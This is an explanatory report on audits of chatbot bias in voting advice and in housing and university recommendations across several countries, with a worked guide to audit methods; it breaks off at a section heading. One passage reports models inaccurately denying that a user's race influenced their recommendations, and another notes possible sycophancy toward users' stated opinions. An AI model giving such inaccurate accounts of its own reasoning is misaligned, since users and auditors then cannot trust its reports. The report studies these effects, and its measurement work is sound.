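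Recommendations are more revealing when a user's description doesn't clearly point to one party. Zilinsky (2026), in *Measuring Partisan Bias and Issue Ownership in AI Models*, a set of slides from the same project, reports on users who could support either party, such as one who is economically conservative but socially liberal. The models recommended the Democrats to these users in 42% of cases and the Republicans in 34%. When users said that they agreed with neither party or felt politically homeless, the models recommended the Democrats in 27.9% of cases and the Republicans in 15.1%.

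No party is correct for someone who rejects both, so a model that names one anyway must be relying on something other than the user's views, probably its baseline lean. Eight of the models leaned significantly towards one party with these users. Six favoured the Democrats, while those from xAI and DeepSeek tended to recommend the Republicans. The average tilt of almost two to one is therefore a poor predictor of what any particular chatbot will recommend.

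Zilinsky also tested a question similar to the farmer's, in which the user said "I worry a lot about crime", or the same about high taxes, accessible health care or school shootings, and asked for advice. Across 1,200 answers, the models that responded to the concern recommended the party that the public associates with the issue. Some models didn't respond to the concern.

People who worry about crime can disagree about what to do about it. One may want longer sentences, while another wants more money for youth work or stricter gun laws. A model that recommends the Republicans to both is using an associative shortcut, this time from a topic to a party. The shortcut may be a reasonable guess about how such people vote, but as advice it ignores what each person wants done.

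### Two Dutch parties for most voters

The audits find far more errors when a model has to choose among several parties on the same side, as it does in a country with many parties. With only two parties, a model that picks the right side has also picked the right party.

Before the Dutch election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection authority tested the chatbots ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland*, 2026). It built voter profiles from the statements in two established voting advice applications, so that each profile fitted a particular party. It then asked the chatbots for the three best parties for each profile and checked whether their advice pointed to the party that the profile was built to fit.

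Press reports differ on the number of profiles. Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) gives 1,500 in total, while Euronews (2025) gives 200 for each party in parliament, which would be 3,000 for 15 parties. One outlet may have counted the profiles from only one voting aid.

The chatbots put one of two parties first in more than 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in more than 80%, according to the authority's press release, *AP warns* (2025). Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the shares as 30% for the far-right PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and social democrats. If every party had the same number of profiles, as Euronews describes, a perfect adviser would have put each of the 15 parties first in about 7% of cases, and any two combined in about 13%.

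Equal shares are the right standard for this test only because the authority chose an equal number of profiles for each party. Real voters aren't spread evenly over 15 parties, and both favoured parties were large. Another of the authority's results doesn't depend on what share each party should get. Even when a profile exactly matched the views of the farmers' party BBB, the Christian democratic CDA, the orthodox Protestant SGP or DENK, a party with strong support among Dutch Muslims, the chatbots almost never put that party first.

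The chatbots recommended GroenLinks-PvdA to most progressive profiles and the PVV to most conservative ones, and hardly ever recommended a party in the centre. The authority calls this a vacuum-cleaner effect. The error may be small for a progressive voter, because GroenLinks-PvdA is at least close to the party that best matches their views, but the PVV is much further from the party that best matches a Christian democrat's.

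Young people are the most likely to seek such advice. The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) describes a survey in which 17.2% of Dutch respondents aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask AI how to vote, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and over. Advice on local elections may also contain more basic errors. In an answer to questions from the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of parliament, the Dutch government cited a broadcaster's report that a voting aid had recommended parties that weren't standing.

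### The right side but the wrong party

*Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) allows a closer look at these mistakes because it used real voters and a published formula for the best match. The study used data from 6,022 people who voted in Germany's 2025 federal election and answered a large survey afterwards. The survey recorded each person's position on three issues (taxes and social spending, immigration, and climate policy) from 1 to 11, and how important each issue was to them from 1 to 5. Gemini 3 Flash received these six numbers for each voter, without age, gender, class or party, and had to recommend one of the parties.

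For comparison, Atkinson and Saproza calculated how well each party fitted each voter:

fit = −(w₁ × |x₁ − z₁| + w₂ × |x₂ − z₂| + w₃ × |x₃ − z₃|)

Here x is the voter's position on an issue, z is the party's position according to political scientists, and w is the issue's importance to the voter. A perfect match scores 0, and the "expert model" recommends the party with the highest score.

Gemini agreed with the expert model for just under 70% of voters. When they differed, they usually chose parties on the same side of politics. The main exception was a sizeable group whom the expert model matched with the centre-left SPD and Gemini matched with the centre-right CDU/CSU. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of the sample, compared with 19–20% for the expert model and the 15% who had voted for it. The additional voters were mainly people whom the expert model matched with the CDU/CSU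 or the economically liberal FDP. Gemini recommended the Left to about 2% of the sample, compared with 5% for the expert model, and recommended the SPD to most of the voters whom only the expert model matched with the Left.

A small error about one party can cause such a switch. Suppose a voter stands at 9 on immigration, which matters a lot to them (w = 5), and at 4 on taxes, which matter less (w = 2). Party A stands at 11 and 4, so its fit score is −(5 × 2 + 2 × 0) = −10. Party B stands at 8 and 6, so its score is −(5 × 1 + 2 × 2) = −9, which makes it the better match. If the model places Party B at 7 on immigration instead, its score falls to −14 and Party A becomes the better match. An error of this size would not put a party from the other end of the scale first.

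Atkinson and Saproza suggest something like this may have happened with the CDU/CSU, if Gemini rates it as more moderate on immigration than the experts do. They also mention that Gemini may follow a different rule, under which voters prefer a party that takes their side forcefully to one whose position is close to theirs. On a scale with its midpoint at 6, this rule multiplies the voter's distance from the midpoint by the party's. For a voter at 9, a party at 8 scores 3 × 2 = 6 and a party at 11 scores 3 × 5 = 15, although the party at 8 is nearer. The rule would favour the AfD in Germany and the PVV in the Netherlands. But it should also have favoured the Left in Germany, which Gemini hardly ever recommended.

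They also suggest that models prefer parties that appear often in the training text. That fits the AfD and the SPD's gains at the expense of the Left. It fits Japan less well, because the Centrist Reform Coalition was a larger party of the left and centre than the Communists.

*Researchers*, a University of Copenhagen press release, describes a test from February and March 2026 in which Stephanie Brandl and colleagues built fictitious voters from the answers that Danish parliamentary candidates had given to a voting advice application. The models recommended the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some models never gave first place to the Conservatives, the Denmark Democrats or Venstre, one of the country's oldest and best-known parties. A pull towards the extremes can't explain the preference for the Moderates.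 The press release doesn't give the share of recommendations each party received, so it is hard to say how strong these preferences were.

In all four countries, the user's opinions largely determine which part of the political spectrum the models recommend, and the models then favour one or two parties there over others that fit as well or better, though no single rule accounts for all the results. A test that scores answers only as left or right would miss most of this. A test that looks only for differences between men and women or between regions would also miss most of it, because the models can favour one party over similar ones for voters of every background.

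The German study also shows how much a refusal rate depends on the way researchers ask. Gemini 3 Flash refused 91.7% of the requests in Zilinsky's audit, which gave it a ready-made sentence for declining, but it advised the German voters when the task was to add a column to a table of 20 people. An ordinary user doesn't supply a refusal sentence or ask for a table column, so neither study measures how often Gemini would advise someone who simply asks.

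Despite Gemini's errors, following its advice would have moved just over half of these voters to a party that fitted them better on the study's three issues than the one they had voted for. About a third would have kept their party, and some 12% would have ended up with a worse fit. The predicted gain was 43% larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most. However, three issues are a narrow basis for a vote, and they leave out the reasons many conservatives have for avoiding the AfD even when its position on immigration is close to theirs. The people who would gain most from the advice are probably also the least likely to notice when Gemini recommends a party that is close to their best match but isn't it.

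## Recommendations that follow the user's race or name

When users ask which party to vote for, their stated opinions affect the recommendation far more than their gender or region. Users seldom state a political opinion when they ask for a neighbourhood or university recommendation, which leaves more room for their identity to affect the answer. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) tested whether identity affects such recommendations in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, using about 120,000 artificial requests to seven models. The latest version of the study uses answers from February 2025.

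In half of the requests, a high-school student with given grades and test scores asked for five US universities. In the other half, a recent graduate with a new job and a fixed budget asked for five neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago. The researchers signalled that the user was White, Black, Hispanic or Asian by adding a label ("Keep in mind that I am Black"), mentioning stereotypical interests such as a sport or a club, or changing a few phrases to a dialect, such as "I be" for "I am". Baseline requests had none of these cues.

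### Measuring who lives in the recommended places

The study's main measure is the average share of the user's own group in the recommended places:

mean share(R, g) = (1 / |R|) × Σ (people of group g in r / all people in r)

Here R is the list of recommendations, |R| is the number of places on it, and the sum runs over every place r. In an invented example, a chatbot recommends three neighbourhoods to a Black user:

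| Neighbourhood | Residents | Black residents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northgate | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Riverside | 20,000 | 4,000 | 20% |
| Eastfield | 5,000 | 3,000 | 60% |

The mean share is (10 + 20 + 60) / 3 = 30%. This is higher than the 23% of all the residents together who are Black, because the measure gives Eastfield as much weight as Riverside despite Eastfield's smaller population. If a user who mentions no race gets Hilltop, which is 6% Black, instead of Eastfield, the mean share for that list is 12%. The identity shift is then 18 points, all from that one replacement. The measure doesn't account for whether Eastfield is cheaper than Hilltop or closer to the user's job.

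### Labels, interests and dialect

The next table shows the mean shares for neighbourhoods, averaged over six of the models. It leaves out Claude 3.5 Sonnet because the published breakdown repeats that model's university figures in the neighbourhood columns.

| User's group | No cue | Dialect | Interests | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 10.4% | 11.0% | 21.0% | 37.0% |
| Hispanic | 30.1% | 32.0% | 39.9% | 46.6% |
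| Asian | 11.9% | 11.5% | 16.1% | 18.5% |
| White | 45.0% | 43.0% | 50.7% | 45.8% |

For Black, Hispanic and Asian users, labels had the largest effect on recommendations, interests had a smaller one and dialect had almost none. Interests mattered less for universities. The average Black share at the recommended universities was 9% without a cue, 12% with stereotypically Black interests and 28% with the label. The label led models to recommend historically Black colleges.

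The label affects the recommendations partly because "keep in mind" is an instruction to take race into account. The interests contain no such instruction, but the researchers chose them by asking each model what it most "uniquely and stereotypically" associated with a group. An ordinary hobby would probably have less effect. The dialect cue was only a few words long, so its weak effect is little evidence of how models respond to people who write whole conversations in a dialect.

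White users got lists with about the same share of White residents whether or not they stated their race. Kantharuban and colleagues conclude that the models' default assumptions favour White users, while others have to reveal more about themselves to get recommendations that fit them. But if the best-known universities and neighbourhoods have many White students and residents, a model that simply recommends famous places will produce the same result without any default assumption about the user's race.

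Recommendations to users who stated their race were also much less varied than the places where people of that race live. The researchers measured this with normalised entropy, which is 0 if a model always recommends one neighbourhood and 1 if it recommends every neighbourhood equally often. Real populations scored between 0.77 and 0.87, and the models between 0.11 and 0.62. Llama 3.1 70B scored lowest, with Black users. The neighbourhoods it recommended to them house 7.8% of the three cities' Black residents, while those recommended by Gemini 1.5 Pro house more than half.

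Some of this uniformity comes from the test's settings, which made the models choose the most likely token every time. The users were also all recent graduates starting a job, who may have reason to prefer fewer neighbourhoods than the general population. Neither point explains why Llama's recommendations were twice as varied for White users as for Black users, with scores of 0.22 and 0.11.

### The reasons a chatbot gives

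The models added a short explanation to each recommendation, and Kantharuban and colleagues looked for the words most typical of the explanations given to each group. When users stated their race, the typical words included "progressive" for Black users and "moderate" for White users. The researchers interpret this as a political difference, with the models recommending more progressive areas to Black users. If they are right, the models linked race to politics even though users had asked only where to live.

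Other differences appeared even when dialect was the only cue. "Bus-accessible" was typical of explanations for Black users and "car-accessible" of those for Asian users, although each means of transport came up equally often in every group's requests. Hispanic students were more often told about "lenient" universities.

Single words are weak evidence, though. "Moderate" could describe rents as easily as politics. The researchers also treat "agricultural" as a stereotype about Black students, but "Greensboro" is on the same list, and that city has a historically Black university with "Agricultural" in its name. The word lists show that the explanations differed between groups, but establishing what the models had assumed about the users would require whole sentences.

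After each list, the user asked, "Did my race influence your recommendations?" and the model had to answer yes or no. Models usually answered yes to Black, Hispanic and Asian users who had stated their race, but did so in at most 7.7% of cases when the only cues to race were interests or dialect. They almost never answered yes to White users.

A model's denial that race had influenced its recommendations was often unreliable. When GPT-4o denied that race had influenced its neighbourhood recommendations for Black users, the mean share was still 15.9%, compared with 12.5% for users who had given no cue. When it answered yes, the share was 35.6%. The answers therefore picked out large shifts but missed many small ones. Kantharuban and colleagues report significant differences after a denial for non-White users in every model, but some gaps were negligible, such as 0.01 points for GPT-4o Mini's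 university recommendations to Black users.

The user can't rely on the model's denial, though a false "no" isn't necessarily a deliberate deception. The model writes its reply from the text of the conversation, and it may have no way to check which words affected its earlier list. It may also have suggested places that suit a hobby without inferring a race.

### Names in real conversations

A first name is a weaker cue than a label, but chatbots often have access to it. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, an OpenAI study, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) used real ChatGPT conversations to study the effect of users' names. First-person fairness is fairness towards the person using the chatbot. Most earlier research concerned third-person fairness, which is fairness towards people a model judges, such as job applicants.

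The researchers took the first message of each conversation and generated new answers to it, changing only the user's name. Their collection contained 1.1 million distinct messages covering 66 common tasks. GPT-4o then compared pairs of answers without knowing which name had received which. It judged whether the difference reflected a harmful stereotype, such as advising John to become a doctor and Mary a nurse, and guessed which answer belonged to which group. Chance alone will sometimes produce such a pair, or its reverse, so the researchers subtracted one rate from the other:

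net rate = rate of stereotyped pairs − rate of reversed pairs

For gender, the net rate was below 0.1% on a random sample of English messages. It was higher for open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate exceeded 2% when users asked for a story, while the newer models' rates stayed below 1% on every task. Race generally had less effect than gender, except in restaurant recommendations, where a user with an Asian-sounding name might be sent to an Asian restaurant. The researchers found no significant differences in the quality of answers.

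These rates are compatible with the large shifts that Kantharuban and colleagues found, because many everyday requests, such as correcting a sentence, leave little room for stereotypes, and GPT-4o counted only differences it rated as harmful. Its ratings were also less reliable for race than for gender. They correlated with people's ratings at 0.86 for gender, but only 0.34 for stereotypes about Hispanic users.

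ChatGPT produced about twice as many harmful stereotypes when the user's name was stored in its memory as when it was in the custom instructions. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from ratings of its answers, made a larger difference. Across four models and tasks, it reduced the net rate of harmful stereotypes to between a third and a twelfth of its earlier level.

In 2026, OpenAI ran a version of this test on GPT-5.6 with more than 600 prompts, chosen because an older model had often given stereotyped answers to them. This version compares only male and female names, so it can't show whether the effect of race has changed. *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, the company's summary of the original study, says that information other than names probably also affects the answers.

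### Answers that depend on earlier messages

The way a user writes is one such source of information. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) used 8,011 real conversations between chatbots and 1,396 people whose demographic details were known. They placed each conversation before a new question and had Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B answer it. The questions covered medical advice, legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries, and the right answer never depended on who was asking.

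In some of these areas, the answers showed statistically significant differences between Black and White users, or between women and men, on more than half of the questions. Chance alone would produce a significant difference on about 5%. But with thousands of conversations per question, even a tiny difference can be significant. Both models suggested lower salaries to most non-White groups than to White users with the same qualifications, though the largest average gap was just over $400.

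On questions of political fact, such as whether climate change is making extreme weather more frequent, older users were more likely to receive the answer conservatives favour, while women and Hispanic users were more likely to receive the answer liberals favour. Conflicting answers to a factual question, unlike differing restaurant recommendations, mean that some users received a false answer.

Black users received more conservative answers than White users. This is the opposite of what American voting patterns would suggest, and it contrasts with the "progressive" neighbourhoods in the other study. One likely reason is that nearly all the Black participants came from Africa. Different cues for the same group can also produce conflicting answers.

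The experiment didn't separate style from content, although the title attributes the effect to the way people talk. The conversations came from the existing PRISM Alignment Dataset, whose creators had asked many of the participants to discuss their values or a controversial subject. Some participants may also have stated their age, religion or politics. The age difference in political answers could therefore be ordinary sycophancy towards political opinions the user expressed earlier in the conversation. Kearney and colleagues leave this question to later work.

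### Has the effect shrunk?

In *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, Lo (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 lists of 120 real New York flats and asked them to choose for renters whose requests differed only in identity cues, including names and housing vouchers. Only one of 48 planned comparisons showed a significant difference, with Claude choosing slightly cheaper flats when the request mentioned a voucher. The demographic make-up of the chosen flats' neighbourhoods didn't differ significantly.

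The models also made a more serious mistake for all users. For 39% of the flats they recommended, the same list included another that was cheaper, was closer to work, and had at least as many bedrooms.

Choosing from a fixed list leaves less room for associations than naming places from memory, and Lo cautions against extending the result to open-ended requests. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (Samad, Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested such requests by asking seven models for five zip codes in each of four cities. In all four cities, at least some models directed Black and White users towards areas with many residents of their own race, and in three cities at least some did the same for Hispanic users. Adding preferences, such as walkability or safety, usually increased the number of models that did this.

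For White users, this may only reflect the baseline, since a model that favoured mostly White areas for everyone would get the same score. That explanation doesn't work for Black users. But Samad and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, so they can't settle whether a stated race still has this effect on current models.

Tests of how models judge other people found similar results for names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) gave 14 models, from GPT-3.5 to the current generation, pairs of applications with typically Black and typically White names. Only one model favoured the White names. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Vohra and Ravikiran in which applications for jobs, loans and medical care differed only by name. None of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after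 correcting for the number of tests. Asking for ratings instead of rankings changed the results about as much as the names did.

Names therefore seem to have little effect on current models in structured tasks. This is only weak evidence of a decline, because OpenAI had already found small effects in 2024. The result also can't be assumed to hold for open-ended recommendations when users state their race.

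Social class still has a clear effect in education. In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026), six models rated students' prospects on a four-point scale. In graduation planning, they rated low-income students 0.59 points below students with no stated background and affluent students 0.39 points above them. In college counselling, they rated African American girls slightly higher than students with no stated background. *Where Should I Study?* (2025) found that the universities Mistral recommended to "low-class" users scored 41% lower on reputation than those it recommended to "high-class" users. Poorer students have good reason to ask about fees, but many prestigious universities offer scholarships, so a student whose list omits these universities may miss a place they could have afforded.

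## How to measure the skew

Names had little effect on current models, while a stated race had a large effect on older ones. The studies used different models, but they also used different cues, tasks and ways of counting the answers. Each of these choices can create or hide a skew, so anyone who runs or reads such a test needs to know how they affect the result.

### An audit step by step

An audit tests a system from the outside, by sending it controlled inputs and comparing the outputs. A small one needs only a chatbot account, a spreadsheet and some patience:

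1. Write the questions before seeing any answers and keep their wording fixed. Twenty questions asked 20 times each are more useful than one question asked 400 times, which can only show how the chatbot handles that question.
2. Change only the identity cue. "I am a farmer" and "I am a teacher" should stand in the same place and be about equally long.
3. Include one version with no identity and one with an irrelevant fact about the user, since any extra sentence might change the answers a little.
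4. Ask every version many times, each time in a new chat, with memory off unless memory is the subject. Mix the versions in random order over the same few days, and run the version with no identity in two separate batches.
5. Decide in advance what counts as a refusal and which measure will settle the question.
6. Delete the cue and any echo of it, such as "As a farmer, you may…", from the answers. Shuffle them and give them to a scorer who doesn't know which version each came from.
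7. Compare the gaps between versions with the gap between the two identical batches.

Hagar's test of memories and election news follows most of these steps. Each model answered every question ten times under each of ten memory conditions, for 3,000 answers in all. Hagar matched each answer given with a memory to one given without a memory by the same model, to the same question, with the search results in the same order. To test whether chance could explain the difference, Hagar randomly swapped the labels "memory" and "no memory" within these pairs, recalculated the average difference, and repeated this 100,000 times. Chance is a poor explanation for the real difference if shuffled labels rarely produce one as large.

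The choice of control can determine whether a small shift counts as a finding. Compared with no memory, the note that the user was a Democrat moved the cited sources 0.035 to the left, which could be chance. Compared with the note about a houseplant, it moved them 0.05 to the left, with a plausible range of 0.02 to 0.09, which excludes zero. The two estimates are nearly the same, but a researcher who chose the control after seeing the results could report either a finding or no finding.

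### Four measures in an invented audit

In an invented country with a Left, a Centre and a Right party, a researcher collects 100 answers to the question of whom to vote for in each version of the prompt:

| Version | Left | Centre | Right | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No identity, first batch | 28 | 18 | 16 | 38 |
| No identity, second batch | 20 | 22 | 14 | 44 |
| "I keep a houseplant" | 22 | 14 | 20 | 44 |
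| "I am a teacher" | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| "I am a farmer" | 10 | 10 | 20 | 60 |

As in the crime example, the directional shift is the score with the identity minus the score without it, where the score is the Right's share minus the Left's. The two batches without an identity together average 15 for the Right and 24 for the Left, a score of −9. The farmer's score is 20 − 10 = 10, so the shift is 19 points to the right, give or take 14. The teacher's score is −20, a shift of 11 points to the left, give or take 17, so this shift could easily be chance.

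This measure ignores the Centre and the refusals. Total variation distance counts every kind of answer:

total variation distance = ½ × Σ |p − q|

Here p and q are the shares of one kind of answer in the two versions, and the sum runs over all kinds. The result is the share of answers that would have to change for the two versions to match. For the farmer and the teacher, the result is (30 + 10 + 0 + 40) / 2 = 40 points.

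Chance can push a directional shift either way, but it can only push a distance up from zero. The two batches without an identity received the same prompt, and their distance is still (8 + 4 + 2 + 6) / 2 = 10 points. This is the noise floor. Theory gives about the same figure:

noise floor ≈ 0.56 × Σ √(p(1 − p) / n)

With n = 100 answers per version, the shares in this example give about 9 points. Four times as many answers would halve it.

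Subtracting the 10-point floor from the 40-point gap between the farmer and the teacher leaves 30 points. The same subtraction reduces the farmer's average distance from the two batches without an identity from 24 points to 14, the teacher's from 22 to 12, and the houseplant's from 9 to −1. The houseplant result is what one would expect from a fact that makes no difference. The subtraction tends to understate large gaps, because chance narrows them almost as often as it widens them. The Algorithms+Elections Project used the same idea to isolate the effect of ChatGPT's memory.

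Entropy measures how narrow the answers are, as it did for the recommended neighbourhoods:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

Entropy runs from 0 to 2 bits when there are four kinds of answer. The teacher's answers have an entropy of 1.92 bits and the farmer's 1.57, so the farmer gets a narrower set. Two versions can have the same entropy but recommend different parties, so an audit also needs to measure the distance between their answers. For places, where there are many possible answers, Kantharuban and colleagues used the mean share of residents who belong to the user's own group.

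The fourth measure is the distance from a reference distribution. It uses the total variation formula, but q is now the distribution the answers ought to have.

### What happens when refusals disappear

Many researchers drop refusals and analyse only the recommendations. In the invented audit, this leaves 80 answers for the teacher (50% Left, 25% Centre, 25% Right) and 40 for the farmer (25% Left, 25% Centre, 50% Right).

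| Farmer compared with teacher | All answers | Recommendations only |
|---|---|---|
| Share for the Right | 20% and 20% | 50% and 25% |
| Directional gap | 30 points | 50 points |
| Total variation distance | 40 points | 25 points |
| The same, minus the noise floor | 30 points | 15 points |
| Entropy | 1.57 and 1.92 bits | 1.50 and 1.50 bits |

The Right makes up the same share of all answers for farmers and teachers, so a newspaper that looked only at this figure would report equal treatment. When refusals are excluded, the Right's share is twice as high for farmers as for teachers. Farmers get a narrower range of answers only because they get more refusals, since the recommendations are equally varied for both groups.

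Neither column is the correct one. The right-hand column shows what the chatbot recommends when it answers, but omits that it refuses farmers three times as often. An audit should therefore report each identity's refusal rate alongside the recommendations, as the Japanese election data also suggested.

### Unbiased compared with what?

To call an answer skewed, a researcher has to say what an unskewed one would be. The standard could be equal treatment, where the chatbot gives the same distribution of answers for every identity, or a policy match, where it names the party whose programme fits the voter's views. Researchers can also compare the chatbot's answers with what members of the group say in surveys, or with the parties' shares of the vote.

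The next table compares the recommendations given to the farmer with these references. The survey and the policy matches are also invented. The last column adds a second chatbot, which recommends parties to every user in proportion to the national vote.

| Reference for farmers | Left, Centre, Right | Distance of the audited chatbot (25, 25, 50) | Distance of the second chatbot (40, 30, 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
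| Equal treatment | Whatever teachers get | 25 | 0 |
| Best policy match | 25, 45, 30 | 20 | 15 |
| Farmers' answers in a survey | 22, 26, 52 | 3 | 22 |
| National vote shares | 40, 30, 30 | 20 | 0 |

The audited chatbot reproduces farmers' opinions almost perfectly, with error well within the noise floor, but it fails on equal treatment. The second chatbot passes on equal treatment but doesn't reproduce farmers' opinions accurately. Both sets of figures are correct, so a company could truthfully advertise either chatbot as unbiased by citing the measure it passes.

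Comparing distributions can also mislead when the goal is good advice for each person. If the audited chatbot's recommendations to farmers are unrelated to their individual views, it names the best-matching party for about 33% of the farmers. A chatbot that always named the Centre would be right for 45%, yet its distance from the distribution of matches would be 55 points, worse than the 20 in the table. Audits of policy matches should therefore check each person's match, as the Dutch data protection authority did when it built each profile to fit a particular party.

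Hagar's experiment shows the same conflict in real data. For each question, nine of the ten articles came from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, three from each group, so a balance of zero is a natural reference. Without any memory, GPT-6.1 Sol's first three sources had a balance of −0.36, which leans left. When the memory identified the user as a Republican, the balance moved 0.24 to the right, to about −0.12. The model treats the Republican differently from everyone else, but it also gives the Republican the more balanced list.

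Survey answers are a suitable reference for questions about public opinion. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026) asked how favourably the public viewed the 2024 presidential candidates and compared the answers from nine model configurations with five major polls. A model that deviates from the polls on this question is wrong about the public, but polls are a much weaker standard for judging whether a tax is a good idea.

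Companies have chosen their own reference points. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, list Anthropic's aim of even-handedness, OpenAI's of objectivity and Meta's of explaining both sides. They regard these choices as value judgements with no objectively right answer. They also note that training a model for truthfulness may make it lean left, and it would then fail a test of balance.

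### The same group signalled in four ways

The reference is easy to agree on for some questions, such as whether two days of unexplained weight loss justify a visit to the doctor, because the answer doesn't depend on the patient's race. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) used such questions in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* to test whether the way an audit signals identity affects its results. They took 501 requests for medical, salary and legal advice from the collection by Kearney and colleagues and expanded them to 14,440 by varying wording, jobs and cities.

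They then presented the users as Black or White and as male or female with four kinds of cue:

- a first name in a memory note, such as "User name is Tyrone", from three separate lists of 200 names
- a translation of the request into African American Vernacular English, as in "I done had unexplained weight loss", for Black users only
- an earlier conversation between a chatbot and a real person from the group, from two existing collections
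- a label, such as "User is a Black male"

Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 received 14.8 million prompts and had to answer each with yes, no or a salary in dollars. Nearly all of the prompts used names or earlier conversations. Only 14,440 used dialect, one for each request.

For every request, Tonneau and colleagues subtracted the average answer without a cue from the average answer with one. They then checked whether two cues shifted the same requests in the same way:

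| Shifts compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Black and White users, same cue | 0.98 |
| Same group, different kinds of cue | 0.66 |
| Same group, two lists of names | 0.99 |
| Same group, two collections of conversations | 0.92 |
| Same group, name and label | 0.84 |
| Same group, conversation and another kind of cue | 0.7 |
| Same group, dialect and another kind of cue | 0.49 |

The kind of cue evidently affected the pattern of answers more than the race it was meant to signal. The answers given to a Black user and a White user who both had a name in memory were more alike than those given to two Black users, one with a name in memory and one who wrote in dialect.

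A correlation of 0.98 doesn't rule out discrimination. If a model suggested $1,000 less to every Black user than to every White user, the correlation would still be 1. The low figure for dialect may also be partly noise, because each request has only one dialect version, while the averages for names combine many names per group.

The direct comparison of outcomes therefore matters more. In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three kinds of advice, Black users got better outcomes than White users with at least one cue and worse outcomes with another, and the two results differed significantly. The comparison of men and women also reversed in eight of the nine. A researcher who used a single cue would have contradicted the majority of the cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. The majority isn't necessarily right, so these figures measure disagreement between audits,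 not their error rate. The cues that differed from the majority most often were dialect and earlier conversations.

Some identity cues are easier for a model to recognise than others. When asked to infer the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified Black users in 99.3% of cases from a label, 9% to 36% from a name (depending on the list of names), 9.7% from dialect and under 2% from an earlier conversation. If an audit uses names and finds no difference, the reason may be that the model didn't infer race from them.

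Cues also change the text in ways that have nothing to do with race. Earlier conversations make a prompt longer and raise its reading level, while dialect translations lower the reading level, which predicted the answers in all nine combinations. OLMo 2 never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet its answers to dialect prompts showed the largest differences of any model, so the wording itself probably caused them. A user who gets worse advice because of dialect is worse off whether the cause is the wording or an inference about race, but the remedy would be different.

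Tonneau and colleagues conclude that audits should use several realistic cues and report the result for each, along with the range across cues, instead of a pooled average. A developer who reads that "race has no effect" should ask which cue the test used. None of the tasks was political, so the correlations can't be applied to voting advice. Results probably depend on the cue there too, since a party label, a union job and a remark about church also differ in wording and in what they convey about a person.

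### Fixed choices and open answers

All three models in this experiment had to reply with one word or one number. This makes the answers easy to count but can change them. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) showed this with the Political Compass Test and models of that time. Most earlier studies had forced models to pick one of the test's options. When models weren't forced to pick, they gave substantively different answers. Their answers also changed with the wording of the statement, with the instruction used to force a choice, and when they could write open-ended replies.

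Bernardelle and colleagues, who used this test on their invented characters, defend the fixed format as a consistent way to compare large numbers of answers. They cite Rozado (2024), who found that models lean in the same direction on many different questionnaires. They limit their conclusions to positions on the test and don't extend them to free political reasoning.

This problem affects an identity audit somewhat less than a measurement of a model's baseline lean. Both versions of the prompt have the same format, so if the format pushes every answer to the left, the push cancels out when the answers are compared. But a forced choice also prevents refusals, which were the largest difference between the farmer and the teacher. A sensible compromise is to ask all the questions in a fixed format, ask a sample of them again as open-ended questions, and check whether both formats show a skew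 in the same direction.

### Who scores the answers

An audit produces thousands of open answers, so another language model usually scores them. Researchers usually check its scores by having people score a sample. People also disagree with each other, so the researcher needs at least two people to score the same answers to know what level of agreement to expect.

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had research assistants grade how ChatGPT responded to a simulated user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. The assistants' scores had a correlation of only 0.41 for individual behaviours, such as flattery, and 0.52 for combined scores of good and bad behaviour. Each assistant agreed more with GPT-5, which graded the same replies, than with the other assistant. GPT-5 may have graded more consistently than the assistants, or it may have applied the written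 instructions more literally. The main results were the same whether the assistants or GPT-5 did the grading, which is better evidence for those results than either correlation.

Agreement is much higher when a question has a right answer. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, reviewed 1,280 automatically scored answers by hand and agreed with 98.7% of the scores. They mostly reviewed answers that the software had marked as wrong or unreadable, so they would have missed most wrong answers that the software had marked as right. Political slant has no answer key, so the 98.7% figure is not good evidence that a judge of slant is reliable.

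A judge with a political lean of its own does less damage than one might expect. If it scores every answer one point too far to the left, the error disappears when the researcher subtracts the baseline. An exaggerated scale doesn't disappear, since a judge that doubles every score also doubles every shift. A simple test for a lean is to take an answer about two invented parties, swap their names and positions throughout, and score both versions:

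judge's lean = (score of the original + score of the swapped version) / 2

An impartial judge might give the original and swapped answers +2 and −2, which average to 0. Scores of +2 and −1 would average to +0.5, a lean of half a point to the right. The swap works less well with real parties, because their records differ and the swapped answer may be false.

### The model and the product

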